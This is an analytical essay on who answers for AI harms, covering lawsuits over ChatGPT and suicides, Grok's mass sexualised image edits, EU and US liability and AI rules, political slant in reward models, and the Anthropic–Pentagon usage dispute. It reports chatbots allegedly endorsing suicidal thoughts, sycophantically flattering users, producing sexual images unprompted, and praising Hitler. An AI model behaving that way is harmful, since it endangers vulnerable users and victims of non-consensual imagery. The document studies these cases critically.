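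This defence combines the users-alone claim, in legal form, with a claim that the use was unforeseeable. The second claim is weak, because a company that forbids a use has thought of it, and OpenAI has said in its own account of its release process that it tested models' answers to questions about suicide. It could also easily have foreseen that teenagers would ignore an age rule and that distressed people would ignore a rule against talking about their distress. Under California law, makers are expected to plan for misuse they could reasonably foresee, and misuse is a complete defence only if it was so extraordinary that nobody could reasonably have expected it.

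OpenAI's arguments about causation are stronger, because an illness that began years earlier might have led to the same death without ChatGPT. The referrals to sources of help partly support the company, since they show that ChatGPT often did what its makers intended. But they also show that it detected the danger more than 100 times, and the conversations still continued.

OpenAI makes a different argument about a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. A woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports the company's reply that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone. The company could foresee that a few of its hundreds of millions of users would discuss planned violence, though it may well be true that nobody there knew of this plan. It is harder to say whether OpenAI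 must read or report private conversations to find those users, since that would mean watching everyone else too.

In February 2026 a California court consolidated 12 suits against OpenAI. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) lists the Raines' case among them. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) summarises eight of the suits, drawing on the motion to consolidate, which it calls partisan. Five of the eight concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

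By 1 December 2026 the group had grown to 33 suits, as The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, so strict product liability would not apply. If the court agrees, the families can still claim negligence, but they will have to prove that the company was careless.

One of the newer suits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026. His family's lawyers, Tech Justice Law (2026), allege that ChatGPT, unprompted, led him into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. They also allege that ChatGPT did not end the conversation or alert anyone when he asked whether he should kill himself. OpenAI had announced its improved safeguards six months before he died and retired GPT-4o two months before. If the allegations are true,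 the improvements were not enough, and OpenAI would find it harder to say it had not known of the danger.

### The states' suits and a bankrupt defendant

The attorneys general of eight American states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. Florida had sued in June, and Texas sued later in the year, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. The eight states mainly allege that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that ChatGPT was safe when it was harmful. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that this closely follows the states' case against Meta. Deception is in one way easier to prove than a family's claim over a death, because it depends on what the company said and knew rather than on why one person died.

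The states also allege that OpenAI used sycophancy and imitated human emotion to manipulate users and keep them engaged. OpenAI's account of its April 2025 update gives the claim some support, because the company said it judged updates partly by patterns of use. But OpenAI withdrew the update within days, which it is unlikely to have done if it wanted its model to flatter people as much as possible. The episode is better evidence of carelessness than of a plan to manipulate. Internal documents might change that, as they did in Meta's case.

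A strong legal claim is worth little if the maker cannot pay. Character.AI, which investors had once valued at more than $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Bankruptcy normally halts lawsuits against a company and leaves people with unpaid claims to share what remains with its other creditors. In early December a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of just over $32 million, which a court still has to approve. The attorneys general of 42 states had objected to a sale of users' chats, which include intimate records of how people came to depend on the product. Character.AI says the service will continue and the buyer will receive adults' data, but not the accounts or data of users under 18.

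### The European Union's new rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly counts software and AI systems as products. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

Under the directive, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use the product, the needs of the group it is meant for, and the effect of any ability to keep learning after release. Foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as the predictable behaviour of children. A company cannot exclude its liability by contract, so terms like those OpenAI cited against the Raines would not protect it. A court may, however, reduce the damages if the injured person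 was also at fault.

The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised harm to a person's mental health. The injured person has to prove the defect, the harm and the link between them, but not that the maker was careless. Once a claim looks plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose evidence, and if the maker refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely. The maker can try to rebut the presumption. These rules would help a family that has a teenager's chat records but no access to the model or its training.

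A maker can usually escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while the product was under its control. The company's own ignorance is not enough if the knowledge existed elsewhere. Midgley could have used this defence for CFCs in 1930, but a chatbot maker could hardly use it for sycophancy, which researchers measured in 2023.

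Makers will probably also argue that the directive does not cover information. The EU's highest court ruled in 2021 that printing dangerous advice about treating pain with horseradish did not make a newspaper a defective product, and the new directive keeps this exception. A company might argue that a chatbot's answers are also information. A claimant would reply that the defect is in the software that produces the answers, much as Kaley's lawyers sued over Instagram's design rather than its posts.

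The 27 member states have until 9 December to write the rules into national law. Germany's government approved its bill only in December 2025. If a country misses the deadline, victims there generally cannot use the directive directly against a private company, although judges must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can. The old 1985 rules still cover chatbots already on sale, unless their makers substantially modify them. Companies update chatbots so often that courts may soon have to decide how large a change makes a new product.

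### Does a published warning show care or foresight?

OpenAI's defenders can treat its publications as evidence of care. The company described emotional reliance before outsiders could measure it in GPT-4o, paid for research and published unfavorable results. After the April update, it explained its mistake in detail. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, compared this explanation to a good outage postmortem, the report engineers write after a system fails so that others can avoid the same fault. Such reports depend on people being able to admit mistakes. If every published warning can be used as evidence in court, lawyers will advise companies to publish less, and users will be no safer. American courts already apply similar reasoning to repairs, and a company's decision to fix a product generally cannot be used to prove that it was negligent before.

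A family's lawyer can answer that the warning proves OpenAI foresaw the harm. After August 2024, the company could not claim to be unaware of the risk of emotional dependence, and a maker that knows of a danger has more reason to act than one that does not. On this view, it is worse to publish a risk and then release updates without testing for it than to overlook the risk.

Both answers can be right, because the warning is evidence of what OpenAI knew, while its later conduct is evidence of how much care it took. The company did the research it had promised, but in May 2025 it still had no pre-release test for reliance or sycophancy, and it did not announce a standard test for reliance until that October. A court that judged OpenAI mainly by this delay would not be punishing it for giving the warning, and a company that gave no warning and delayed just as long would deserve no better treatment.

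A warning also has to reach the people at risk. Mathias Habib's father told The San Francisco Focal that his son would not have touched ChatGPT if he had known there was a risk. On page 20 of a technical report, OpenAI had written about emotional reliance. Researchers and lawyers would find it there, but a 15-year-old using ChatGPT for schoolwork almost certainly would not.

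## Grok's image editor, 2026: who answers for what users make?

The families suing OpenAI allege that ChatGPT led people towards harm they had not gone looking for. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, mostly gave its users what they asked for. In the winter of 2025–26 many of them asked it to undress people in photographs. Each of those pictures began with a user's request, so if users alone are ever responsible for what a product makes, they should be here. xAI also owned X, the social network where much of this happened, which made one company both developer and deployer. (SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, took over xAI in February 2026.)

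### Nine days on X

In December 2025 X let all its users generate and edit images with Grok. Anyone could reply to a stranger's photo, mention Grok and tell it, for example, to put the person in a bikini. The Grok account then posted the altered picture publicly.

News outlets soon reported an apology in Grok's name for a sexualised picture of two young girls, posted on 28 December. But according to Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026), a user had prompted Grok to write the apology, and xAI itself had said nothing for days. The apology is therefore poor evidence of what the company knew or planned to do.

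On 31 December Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and requests rose sharply. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images from that day to 8 January, up from 311,762 in the nine days before. Their newspaper, the New York Times, and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, each estimated how many were sexualised. Musk had sued the CCDH in 2023 over its research on X. A court dismissed that suit, and an appeal was pending.

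| | New York Times | CCDH |
|---|---|---|
| Images examined | 525,000 from 1–7 January | Random sample of 20,000 from 29 December–8 January |
| What it counted | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of women, men and children |
| Share of images | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | 1.8 million | 3 million |

The Times used one AI model to find women in the pictures and another to judge whether the pictures were sexual, and people then checked a selection. CCDH counted any picture of a person in underwear or swimwear, which may explain part of the gap. It also found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and scaled this up to about 23,000. Because the sample contained so few cases, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, even if CCDH judged every age correctly.

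Both totals may include images that broke no law. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that CCDH did not examine the original photos or the prompts, or determine who had consented. The figures would include a bikini picture that a woman requested of herself. But even if only one in ten of the images in the Times's lower estimate lacked consent, Grok would have made 180,000 such images in nine days. By comparison, Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos of real people, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

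On 8 January X restricted the Grok account's image tools, previously free with daily limits, to paying users, while the separate Grok app stayed free, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). On 14 January X added a restriction for all users in every country, under which the account would no longer alter pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing (*Undressed Images Spur Regulators*). About a week later, Conger and colleagues found that the account mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and that Grok's app and website still let users make sexual content in private. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that had found explicit material still on the platform.

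Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in January. Ofcom, the British regulator, opened an investigation that could lead to a fine of up to 10% of X's worldwide revenue, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). The European Commission also began an investigation in January. It was still unfinished on 3 December, when Vergnolle (2026) called for serious consequences in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*. In the United States, Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies on 23 November, and New Mexico followed on 1 December.

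### Is Grok like a pen?

Early in January an X user called DogeDesigner answered the critics: "A pen doesn't decide what gets written. The person holding it does." Roboin's *Misuse of Grok image editing on X is surging* (2026) reports that Musk replied in support, warning that people who used Grok to create illegal content would be treated like people who uploaded it. In a statement quoted by TechSpot, X also warned that such users "will suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". On 14 January Musk added that Grok "does not spontaneously generate images" and acts only on users' requests.

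In November, the SpaceX subsidiary that now runs Grok similarly blamed "bad actors" for misusing the tool and said they should face prosecution, according to Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*. It also said it had acted promptly to tighten its protections.

Musk's warning does not amount to a claim that users alone are responsible, because a company can threaten to punish its users and still accept a share of the responsibility. The pen comparison comes much closer to that claim, since nobody blames a pen company for a threatening letter. But Grok differs from a pen in several ways that matter to responsibility.

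Unlike a pen, Grok's image editor added content of its own to what users made. A user supplied a photo and a few words, and the model generated the skin, the pose and the light, using patterns from data that xAI had chosen. Sometimes it added more than the user had asked for. In August 2025, Jess Weatherbed of The Verge asked Grok's new video tool to show Taylor Swift celebrating at a festival and chose the "spicy" setting. The tool showed Swift topless, though Weatherbed had not asked for nudity. According to Faisal (2026), in *New Mexico Sues Elon Musk and xAI Over Grok Images of Children*, the state alleges that employees, testers and users warned xAI that Grok was prone to producing abusive material "even unprompted". No court has tested that allegation yet.

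The Grok account also published the results. Someone who draws an obscene picture of a neighbour has to find a way to show it to people, but on X the picture went straight into a public conversation, where the person in it and everyone she knew might see it.

Drawing a realistic picture takes skill and hours of work, while Grok's edits were free and took a few words. The number of images rose about fourteenfold within days over New Year, too fast for a change in users' characters to explain. This fits David Morrow's argument that technology can cause harm by making an option easier to choose. The ease of editing does not excuse the users, but it means that whoever made it so easy contributed to the number of victims.

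xAI also has more control than a pen maker, which never learns what its customers write and could not stop them. xAI's computers processed every request, and the January restrictions show that the company could change Grok's behavior within days. Musk himself effectively conceded this control when he described the sensible policy of programming Grok to refuse illegal requests.

It is less clear how much the company gained. On 6 January, X's head of product announced that four days of heavy traffic had brought the highest engagement in the site's history. He did not mention the images, and American forces had captured Venezuela's president on 3 January, which would have drawn people to X anyway. *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports Virginia's allegation that Musk's companies saw "a market opportunity for more profits" in letting users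 make such pictures. After X restricted the tool to subscribers, it sold access for six days while the tool could still undress people in images. Lawmakers and victims called the restriction "insulting", according to *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation* (Nolan, 2026). Profiting from customers does not in itself distinguish X from a pen maker, so profit matters mainly as a possible reason for the company's delay.

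A better comparison is an illustrator who draws for any passer-by for free and hangs the results in the shop window. If a customer ordered a sexual picture of a child and the illustrator drew it, the police would arrest them both. xAI's employees did not review each request as an illustrator would, but the company decided how carefully its systems would check them.

None of this refutes the value-neutrality thesis. A program that changes the clothes in a photo has ordinary uses, such as showing a shopper how a coat would look, so it probably does not embody a bad value by Miller's test. Joseph Pitt, who warned against blaming the machine, could hold both that Grok's editor contains no values and that xAI ran it carelessly.

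### Six years of undressing apps

DeepNude, the first well-known app of this kind, appeared in June 2019. Its maker withdrew it within days, saying people were too likely to misuse it. Many similar apps followed. When San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 undressing websites in 2024, his office said people had visited them 200 million times in six months. X had its own warning in January 2024, when fake sexual pictures of Taylor Swift spread so widely on the site that it temporarily blocked searches for her name.

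The most specific warning came in May 2025, when the technology news site 404 Media reported that X users were replying to women's photos with requests that Grok remove their clothes, and that Grok was responding with pictures of the women in bikinis or lingerie. The surge about seven months later involved the same misuse of Grok on X. New Mexico alleges that xAI's own staff and testers also warned the company, but Bot Mutiny's *New Mexico Sues Musk and xAI Over Grok* (2026) notes that the state's announcement does not date those warnings. Even without them, the published reports are enough to make the harm foreseeable.

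The European Union's Digital Services Act also required X, as a very large platform, to assess such risks every year. Vergnolle found that none of X's three reports had assessed Grok, and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She concludes that Grok, which X might argue was a separate service, was either part of X or a related system, and the law covers both. She also cites a Washington Post report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025.

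Other companies had tried to prevent this misuse. Before launching its image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, OpenAI removed the most explicit pictures from the training data, and at first it did not let users upload realistic faces. Such measures do not always work. In December 2025, Wired reported that people had used both ChatGPT and Google's Gemini to turn photos of clothed women into bikini pictures. xAI can fairly say that its rivals' products could be misused too, but it had examples of how to make the misuse harder. According to New Mexico's complaint, xAI marketed Grok for "spicy" content prohibited on other AI models.

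Most of the language researchers in Julian Michael's survey objected to releasing systems that are easy to misuse, and misusing Grok took one sentence.

### Filters, open models and the user's blame

Defenders of xAI can reply that strict filters block lawful pictures. Suppose a filter stops 95% of abusive requests and blocks 2% of lawful ones. If 1% of a million requests are abusive, the filter stops 9,500 abusive requests but also blocks 19,800 lawful ones, such as those for a swimwear shop's catalogue or a woman's edit of her own holiday photo. If 40% are abusive, it stops 380,000 abusive requests and blocks 12,000 lawful ones. The objection is therefore serious in an ordinary week but much weaker for the first week of January.

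A developer can also make restrictions less of a burden by applying them to edits of real people's photographs and leaving invented characters alone, much as X did on 14 January. But a photo doesn't show whether the person in it agreed to the edit. Allowing edits without checking for consent harms people who never agreed, while blocking them all stops users who had permission. Wrongly blocking an edit is usually easier to put right, because a shopkeeper can hire a photographer instead, but nobody can recall a sexual picture that strangers have copied.

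Filters on Grok also don't affect image models that anyone can download. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found almost 35,000 downloadable model variants tuned to produce images of particular people, 96% of them women. Users had downloaded these variants almost 15 million times since late 2022. Making one could take as few as 20 pictures and 15 minutes on a powerful graphics card.

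David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus, whose interviews with AI engineers showed how the engineers divide up responsibility, had earlier interviewed contributors to an open-source deepfake project with Laura Dabbish and James Herbsleb. *Limits and Possibilities for "Ethical AI" in Open Source* (2022) reports that the contributors appealed to "Freedom 0", the free-software principle that anyone may run a program for any purpose. They also tended to believe that technology is neutral and that deepfakes would have arrived even without their work. These beliefs shaped what they thought they could do.

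Widder and colleagues distinguish harm caused by how developers build a program from harm caused by how people use it. Open code helps with faults in the program, since anyone can inspect it and suggest a repair. It does little to stop someone from using a working program for a bad purpose, and may help them do so.

The contributors were right that nobody can recall published copies, but developers of open models still choose the training data, the default settings and whether to publish at all. In 2022, for example, Stability AI filtered sexual images out of the training data for its open image model Stable Diffusion 2. This made misuse harder but didn't prevent it, because anyone with suitable pictures could train the ability back in. Some users also complained that the model had become worse at drawing people.

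xAI cannot borrow the contributors' excuse, because it ran the editor on its own computers and could change it whenever it liked. It could argue instead that abusers would simply have moved to an open model. Some surely would, but installing one takes effort, and the number of images on the Grok account fell sharply after X merely began charging for the tool. Nobody has shown how many of the people who stopped went elsewhere.

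A remaining moral objection is that blaming makers may weaken users' sense of responsibility. Pitt raised this worry about guns, and it is stronger here because asking for a sexual picture of a real child is a serious crime whatever the software does. But a company's failure to refuse the request does not make the user any less guilty. Courts divide compensation between defendants, as the jury did between Meta and YouTube, but they do not have to divide criminal guilt that way.

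The authorities have pursued both the users and the company. *Grok stories* (Masnick and Bode) says police have arrested people for making child abuse material with Grok, in some cases after X reported them. In July 2026 xAI sued a South Carolina man over such material, while other plaintiffs were suing xAI for producing it. *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026) calls xAI's suit the first of its kind. xAI may well deserve to win that suit and to lose some of the suits against it.

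Leaving the tool open may also have weakened users' sense of responsibility. Someone who saw thousands of these pictures in public, and the site's owner joking about the trend, could easily conclude that the company did not mind. Punishing users afterwards is slow, and investigators cannot trace who made each of a million requests. A filter applies to every request before the picture exists.

### Foreseeable misuse in the EU's AI Act

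The European Union's AI Act has a term, *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, for the kind of use that xAI blamed on bad actors. It means use that departs from a system's intended purpose but may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. The original Act applied the term mainly to "high-risk" systems, such as software that helps to choose job applicants. Makers of these systems must look for the risks of such misuse and reduce them, but an image editor is not normally a high-risk system.

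An amendment of 2026 extended the idea to image tools. Since 2 December the Act has banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic pictures of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activities without that person's explicit consent. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, reproduces the text. A provider, the Act's word for a developer that puts a system on the market, breaks the rule in either of two situations:

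1. The provider intends the system to make such material.
2. The system's design makes such material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. The safeguards must reliably prevent the material, taking foreseeable misuse into account, and the provider must also correct misuse that it observes or that people report.

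A deployer breaks the rule only if it uses the system for the purpose of making such material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies.

To defend itself under these rules, a provider has to show that its safeguards were adequate, not just that a user typed the request. This standard is reasonable because it does not require a perfect filter. If the ban had applied in January 2026, a prosecutor could have pointed to 404 Media's May 2025 report as evidence that the outcome was foreseeable and reproducible.

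The ban might still have missed many of the pictures. A bikini covers a person's intimate parts, so an edit that puts a clothed woman in one may fall outside the wording, however humiliating she finds it. For open models, the rule seems to cover a developer whose model makes such pictures as soon as someone downloads it, but it is unclear whether 15 minutes of further training with 20 photos counts as a "significant technical modification". The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

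American law has mostly focused on publication. The Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and gave platforms 48 hours to remove them after a valid request. Minnesota went further with a law aimed at the apps and websites that make the images. National Memo's *Musk Fighting To Protect AI Apps (Such As Grok)* (2026) reports that xAI asked a federal court in July to block the Minnesota law.

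The day after the EU's ban on AI undressing tools took effect, people in the EU could still open nine of the ten most popular websites offering them, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026). One day is too short to judge how well the law will be enforced, but anonymous operators of small sites can ignore a fine more easily than a company with offices and revenue in Europe. The ban may therefore have the most effect on large products such as Grok, where the pictures also reached the most people.

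## The US government and AI companies: who sets a system's values and uses?

The EU's ban on undressing tools restricts what developers may offer to anyone, whereas the US government has put pressure on developers mainly as a customer. It wants the chatbots it buys to be free of political slant and available to its armed forces for any lawful use. The first demand concerns a model's values and the second its uses. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war (the Trump administration's name for the secretary of defense), made both demands in one passage of a January 2026 memorandum.

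### The order against "woke AI"

President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025) on 23 July 2025. It starts from the premise that developers can build "ideological biases or social agendas" into AI models. One of its examples is a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's Founding Fathers, which Google's Gemini did in February 2024. Google explained that it had tuned the image generator to show a range of people and had not accounted for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The example fits the order well because a deliberate design choice had produced false pictures.

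Under the order, agencies may buy only language models that follow two principles. *Truth-seeking* means giving accurate answers and admitting uncertainty. *Ideological neutrality* requires a model to be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgements in a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them. A developer can therefore keep a slant by disclosing it. The word "intentionally" also seems to exempt unintended slants, such as those a model may pick up from its training text.

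The order's description of DEI makes the principles of truthfulness and neutrality hard to satisfy together. The description includes the "incorporation" of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism, which researchers study and disagree about. A model that explains the evidence for either concept might seem to break the neutrality rule, but one that leaves the evidence out would be less truthful. A critic at Brookings asked what freedom from ideological dogmas means in practice.

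The Office of Management and Budget's guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), followed on 11 December. It restates the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI". Agencies must ask a vendor for its acceptable use policy, instructions for users, a way for users to report answers that violate the principles, and a summary of the model's training, risks and test scores. If an agency needs more assurance, for instance about a chatbot that serves the public, it can also ask for the standing instructions the model receives, bias test results, and any changes made to comply with foreign law. Agencies should avoid demanding the model's weights.

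The guidance sets no minimum score for models, so a vendor may be able to comply largely by using documents that big developers already publish. Hickok (2026) criticised it for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. But a vendor that refuses to correct a violation can lose the contract, and the order requires it to pay for removing its model.

Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to change their purchasing rules. According to Digital Policy Alert, the guidance expires on 11 December 2027 unless the budget office's director decides otherwise.

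### How raters give a model its leanings

Further training on human judgements can give a model political leanings that its developer did not intend. From raters' choices between pairs of answers, the developer trains a second model, the *reward model*, to give each answer a score, *r*, so that the difference between two scores predicts which answer raters will prefer. The standard formula, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is

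P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. Solving for the gap gives r_A − r_B = ln(p / (1 − p)), where *p* is the share of raters who prefer A.

If a user asks whether to raise the minimum wage, one accurate answer could focus on higher pay and another on lost jobs.

| Raters who prefer A | Gap, r_A − r_B | Answer with the higher score |
|---|---|---|
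| 70% | +0.85 | A |
| 50% | 0 | Neither |
| 40% | −0.41 | B |

Changing the raters can reverse the ranking, even if the developer never asked about their politics. If a developer hires from two groups, and 70% of the first group but only 40% of the second prefer A, then A ranks higher when more than a third of the raters come from the first group.

Training can also exaggerate a majority preference. The developer trains the language model to earn high scores but penalises it for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. If training reaches its optimum, it multiplies the model's original odds of giving answer A rather than B by exp((r_A − r_B)/β), where r_A and r_B are the answers' scores and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the model originally gave A and B equally often, and 70% of raters prefer A. With β = 1, the trained model gives A 70% of the time. With β = 0.25, the odds rise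 to about 30 to 1 and it gives A 97% of the time, so the answer preferred by the other 30% of raters almost disappears.

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Shibani Santurkar, Esin Durmus and colleagues compared language models' answers to about 1,500 questions from American opinion surveys with the answers of 60 groups of Americans. Models trained further on human judgements had moved towards the views of liberal, educated and well-off people. One of these models expressed approval of President Biden more than 99% of the time, a rate no large group of Americans matched.

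Slant can also come from sources other than raters. Suyash Fulay and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, trained reward models only to prefer true statements to false ones. The models still tended to score left-leaning political statements higher than right-leaning ones. This slant might come from the examples of true statements or from the text the models had learned from earlier, and the experiment does not show which.

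The formula also gives each answer a single score, as if all raters wanted the same thing to different degrees. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* examined 94 research papers on giving AI human values and found that most never define what a value is and use preferences as a substitute. It also notes that researchers increasingly use AI models in place of human raters. This makes training cheaper, but the rating model has its own biases.

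### Values in writing

Some developers now publish the values they want a model to have. Anthropic trains Claude on a document it calls a constitution. One version of the method resembles the procedure above, except that a model does part of the raters' work by comparing pairs of answers against written principles. Under the constitution's January 2026 version, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions and generally not volunteer opinions on the most divisive ones. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, models should similarly have no agenda of their own and present political questions objectively.

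These documents let outsiders criticise a developer's choices, but they record only what the developer intended. xAI has published Grok's standing instructions since May 2025. That July, after changes meant to make it less politically correct, Grok praised Hitler in posts on X. xAI blamed outdated instructions that had become active by mistake, including one not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct.

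For *How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image*, The New York Times (2025) asked successive versions of Grok 41 political questions. By 11 July, the updates had moved its answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy, and to the left on about a third, mostly those about social issues. A few sentences of instruction can evidently shift a model's politics, though not always in the direction its owner wants.

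### Testing for slant

In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall (2025) asked more than 10,000 Americans to judge the slant of 24 models' answers to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, people saw nearly all the models as leaning left. Both Republicans and Democrats saw this slant, though Democrats saw less of it. When the researchers told a model to be neutral, people found its answers less slanted.

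Because Republicans and Democrats agreed, the result is hard to dismiss as Republican suspicion. But the study measured whether answers seemed slanted, not whether they were accurate, and an answer can seem slanted because the evidence favours one side. Thirty questions also cover only a small part of politics.

In October 2025 OpenAI described a test of its own models that used about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with wording that ranged from liberal to conservative and from calm to hostile. Another model graded each answer for five faults, such as stating a political opinion as the model's own, covering only one side or dismissing the user's view. GPT-5 scored about 30% better than earlier models. Emotionally charged liberal prompts made the models' answers less balanced than charged conservative prompts did.

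OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in ordinary use showed signs of political bias. Most conversations aren't about politics, so this figure is weak evidence of how the model handles political questions. ChatGPT was receiving about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, so 0.01% would be about 250,000 answers a day.

Anthropic's test, published in November 2025, used 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, such as one request to argue for a policy and another to argue against it. Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to grade whether a model had helped equally well with both. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97% of pairs, Grok 4 in 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94%, GPT-5 in 89% and Meta's Llama 4 in 66%.

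Anthropic used its own model to grade its rivals, which invites suspicion, but it published the test, and GPT-5 agreed with Claude's grades on 92% of the samples it checked. Human graders agreed with one another less often, about 85% of the time. The grading models may make the same mistakes, since developers train them on similar text. The gaps between the top four are too small to matter much, but Llama's lower score probably reflects a real difference. The companies have since replaced all the models tested.

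The public can see a left-leaning slant while the companies find near-balance because the tests measure different things. A model could write equally good speeches for and against gun control on request and still lean one way when asked what the government should do about guns.

### Neutrality by degrees

Jillian Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI is Impossible—But Here Is How to Approximate It*, argue that no model can be fully neutral, because people choose its data and raters and decide which questions count as political. Even refusing to answer can favour one side, for instance by keeping voters from learning about a scandal. Following the philosopher Joseph Raz, Fisher and colleagues treat neutrality as a matter of degree, and list eight ways to get closer to it. For example, a model can decline to answer, present several reasonable views or disclose its leaning,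 and a country can have many models with different leanings.

This argument is weaker than the impossibility result about COMPAS, which follows from algebra once people agree on the definitions, because here there is no agreed definition to start from. But developers still have to choose which views to balance, since few people want a chatbot to give equal space to the view that vaccines contain microchips. The order's first principle allows for this by putting accuracy ahead of balance on factual questions.

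The methods of approximating neutrality also conflict. A model that declines all political questions treats both sides alike, but it is useless to a student writing about the minimum wage. If a model presents every view, somebody has to choose which views to include. Disclosing a model's slant does not remove it, and most users will never read the disclosure. Having many models is the only one of these methods that does not require agreement on where the political centre lies, but people may then choose the chatbot that flatters them.

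Developers should still try to make their systems even-handed. Neither Llama, at 66%, nor Gemini, at 97%, is perfect, but a user with unpopular opinions would notice the difference between them. An agency could reasonably go further than the present guidance and require a minimum score on a published test of paired requests, provided that people from different parties had helped to write the test.

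### "All lawful uses"

The guidance on slant exempts national security systems. The government's larger dispute over those systems has been about how they may be used. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Department of War awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed the department to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and even to conduct offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine selects and attacks targets without a person deciding.

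According to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the department asked Anthropic in autumn 2025 to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a *supply chain risk*, a label Congress created for suppliers that might sabotage government systems, or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security, while the second treated it as essential.

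The department's main argument is that voters elect the president and Congress to decide what the armed forces may do, and nobody elected Anthropic. Hegseth accused the company of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The department also has a practical objection, that a commander under attack could hardly wait for Anthropic to grant an exception to a restriction. According to Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, Anthropic's leaders said in December that the department would have to telephone them for one. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the department on similar grounds, arguing that a vendor creates operational uncertainty by reserving control over lawful military uses.

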